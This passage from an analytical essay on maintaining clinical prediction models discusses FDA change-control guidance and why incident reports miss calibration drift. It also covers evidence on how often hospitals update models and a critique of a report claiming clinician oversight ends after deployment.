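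The FDA says that not every question in its guidance will apply to every device, and manufacturers don't have to answer yes to those that do. The guidance therefore gives hospitals no general right to refuse an update. Such a right would be useful when staff know that the update reflects a temporary change. But if many hospitals used it, the vendor would have to monitor several versions with fewer patients on each, and drift would take longer to detect.

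Whoever controls an update should be responsible for it. If the vendor's software selects the data and installs the new version, the vendor should have to show that the update was safe. The hospital should have to report local changes, and should be accountable if it keeps using a model after its staff have found a serious problem. These are suggestions for a contract, and a court might divide the blame differently.

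### Why incident reports miss drift

Incident reports are a poor way to discover miscalibration, because each report describes one patient and miscalibration is visible only across many. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 5% risk of sepsis, but their true risk is 10%. About 100 of them develop sepsis instead of the predicted 50, and nobody can tell which 50 are the extra cases.

If staff filed a report for one sepsis case in 50, the hospital would get two reports instead of the one it would expect from an accurate model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Comparing the 100 observed cases with the 50 expected ones would reveal the error immediately, because chance would normally change the total by only about seven.

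Reports can also rise without drift, for example because more hospitals have started using the model or because one hospital has reminded its staff to report problems. Interpreting the number of reports requires knowing how many patients the model assessed and what share of problems staff reported. Reports are more useful for detecting sudden, visible faults, such as a model that reads a laboratory result in the wrong units.

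The FDA recognises part of the problem in its appendix. It asks how manufacturers will track diagnostic errors that don't meet the criteria for an adverse event, and asks separately about monitoring real-world performance. Many effects of a miscalibrated model would not meet those criteria. For instance, if a doctor ignores an unhelpful score, there is no injury to report.

### How often hospitals update their models

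Saelmans and colleagues found that seven of 56 models (13%) had been updated, which is still the best figure on practice. The seven came from only four of the 37 publications in their review, and three were in a single paper. Only one model had a reported time between development and updating, which was two years. The review therefore offers little evidence about how hospitals organise regular updates.

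The 13% figure may be too low. Many of the papers describe a model's introduction, so they leave out any updates made after publication. Hospitals may also update models without publishing the changes. But the figure could also be too high, because teams that publish are probably better organised than most, and Saelmans and colleagues warn that models that failed to make an impact may not have been published. The review covers only models that predict future events, and its search ended in January 2024.

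Its findings on calibration are more worrying. Researchers checked calibration during the development of only 18 of the 56 models (32%), in six of the 15 external validations, and in 11 of the 38 studies of a model's effect in practice. A hospital that did not measure calibration at the start can find out whether its model is poorly calibrated now, but not whether its calibration has changed.

Two hospital groups, one in Taiwan and one in Austria, accounted for about a quarter of the models. Their models predicted outcomes such as sepsis, delirium and admission to intensive care. Both groups had set up teams early on that included medical experts, data scientists and specialists in the hospital's information system, and these teams met often to discuss their models. Saelmans and colleagues credit this arrangement with helping to get models into use.

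Yet the review records no update to any of these models. Most of the Taiwanese papers appeared in 2023 or 2024, so some of the models may have been too new to need updating. The Austrian papers date from 2019 to 2022, but they too may describe only the first months of use. The two groups are good evidence that mixed teams can introduce models, but not that they maintain them well.

Saelmans and colleagues recommend that every team write a plan that says when and how it will update its model. A PCCP contains much the same information. A hospital with an unregulated model could use the PCCP's structure without involving the FDA, and add the name of the clinician who should be told about each change.

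### Clinician oversight after launch

A November 2026 report, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), appears to show that human oversight of hospital AI "vanishes the moment the software goes live". It describes a review of clinical AI deployments across 12 studies. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for ongoing clinician oversight after deployment.

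The conclusion goes beyond the finding, because a hospital can have oversight arrangements that a study doesn't mention. Researchers who want to show that a model predicts sepsis accurately have little reason to describe the committee that will review it next year. Michigan's committee paused the sepsis alerts in 2020, but a paper about a model's accuracy might never mention such a committee. Yesil doesn't name the review or explain what the 12 studies set out to report, so readers can't judge how likely such omissions are.

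The sample of 12 studies is also small. If one deployment in five had formal oversight, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the 12 had it, even if they were a random sample and every study had described its arrangements fully. The finding is compatible with formal oversight being uncommon, but it is not strong evidence that formal oversight is absent everywhere.

Yesil also warns that health systems without clinical monitoring risk "full legal liability" when a tool fails, but cites no law or court case. Yesil's practical recommendation is more convincing. Yesil notes that hospitals lack standard ways to feed clinicians' observations into model updates, and reports that researchers have published a six-point checklist covering governance from design to maintenance.

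Researchers could establish how common oversight is by surveying hospitals and requesting records instead of relying on published studies. For each model in use, they would ask who is responsible, when a clinician last reviewed its performance, and what changed as a result. A hospital that could name a committee but no review or decision would count as having only nominal oversight.
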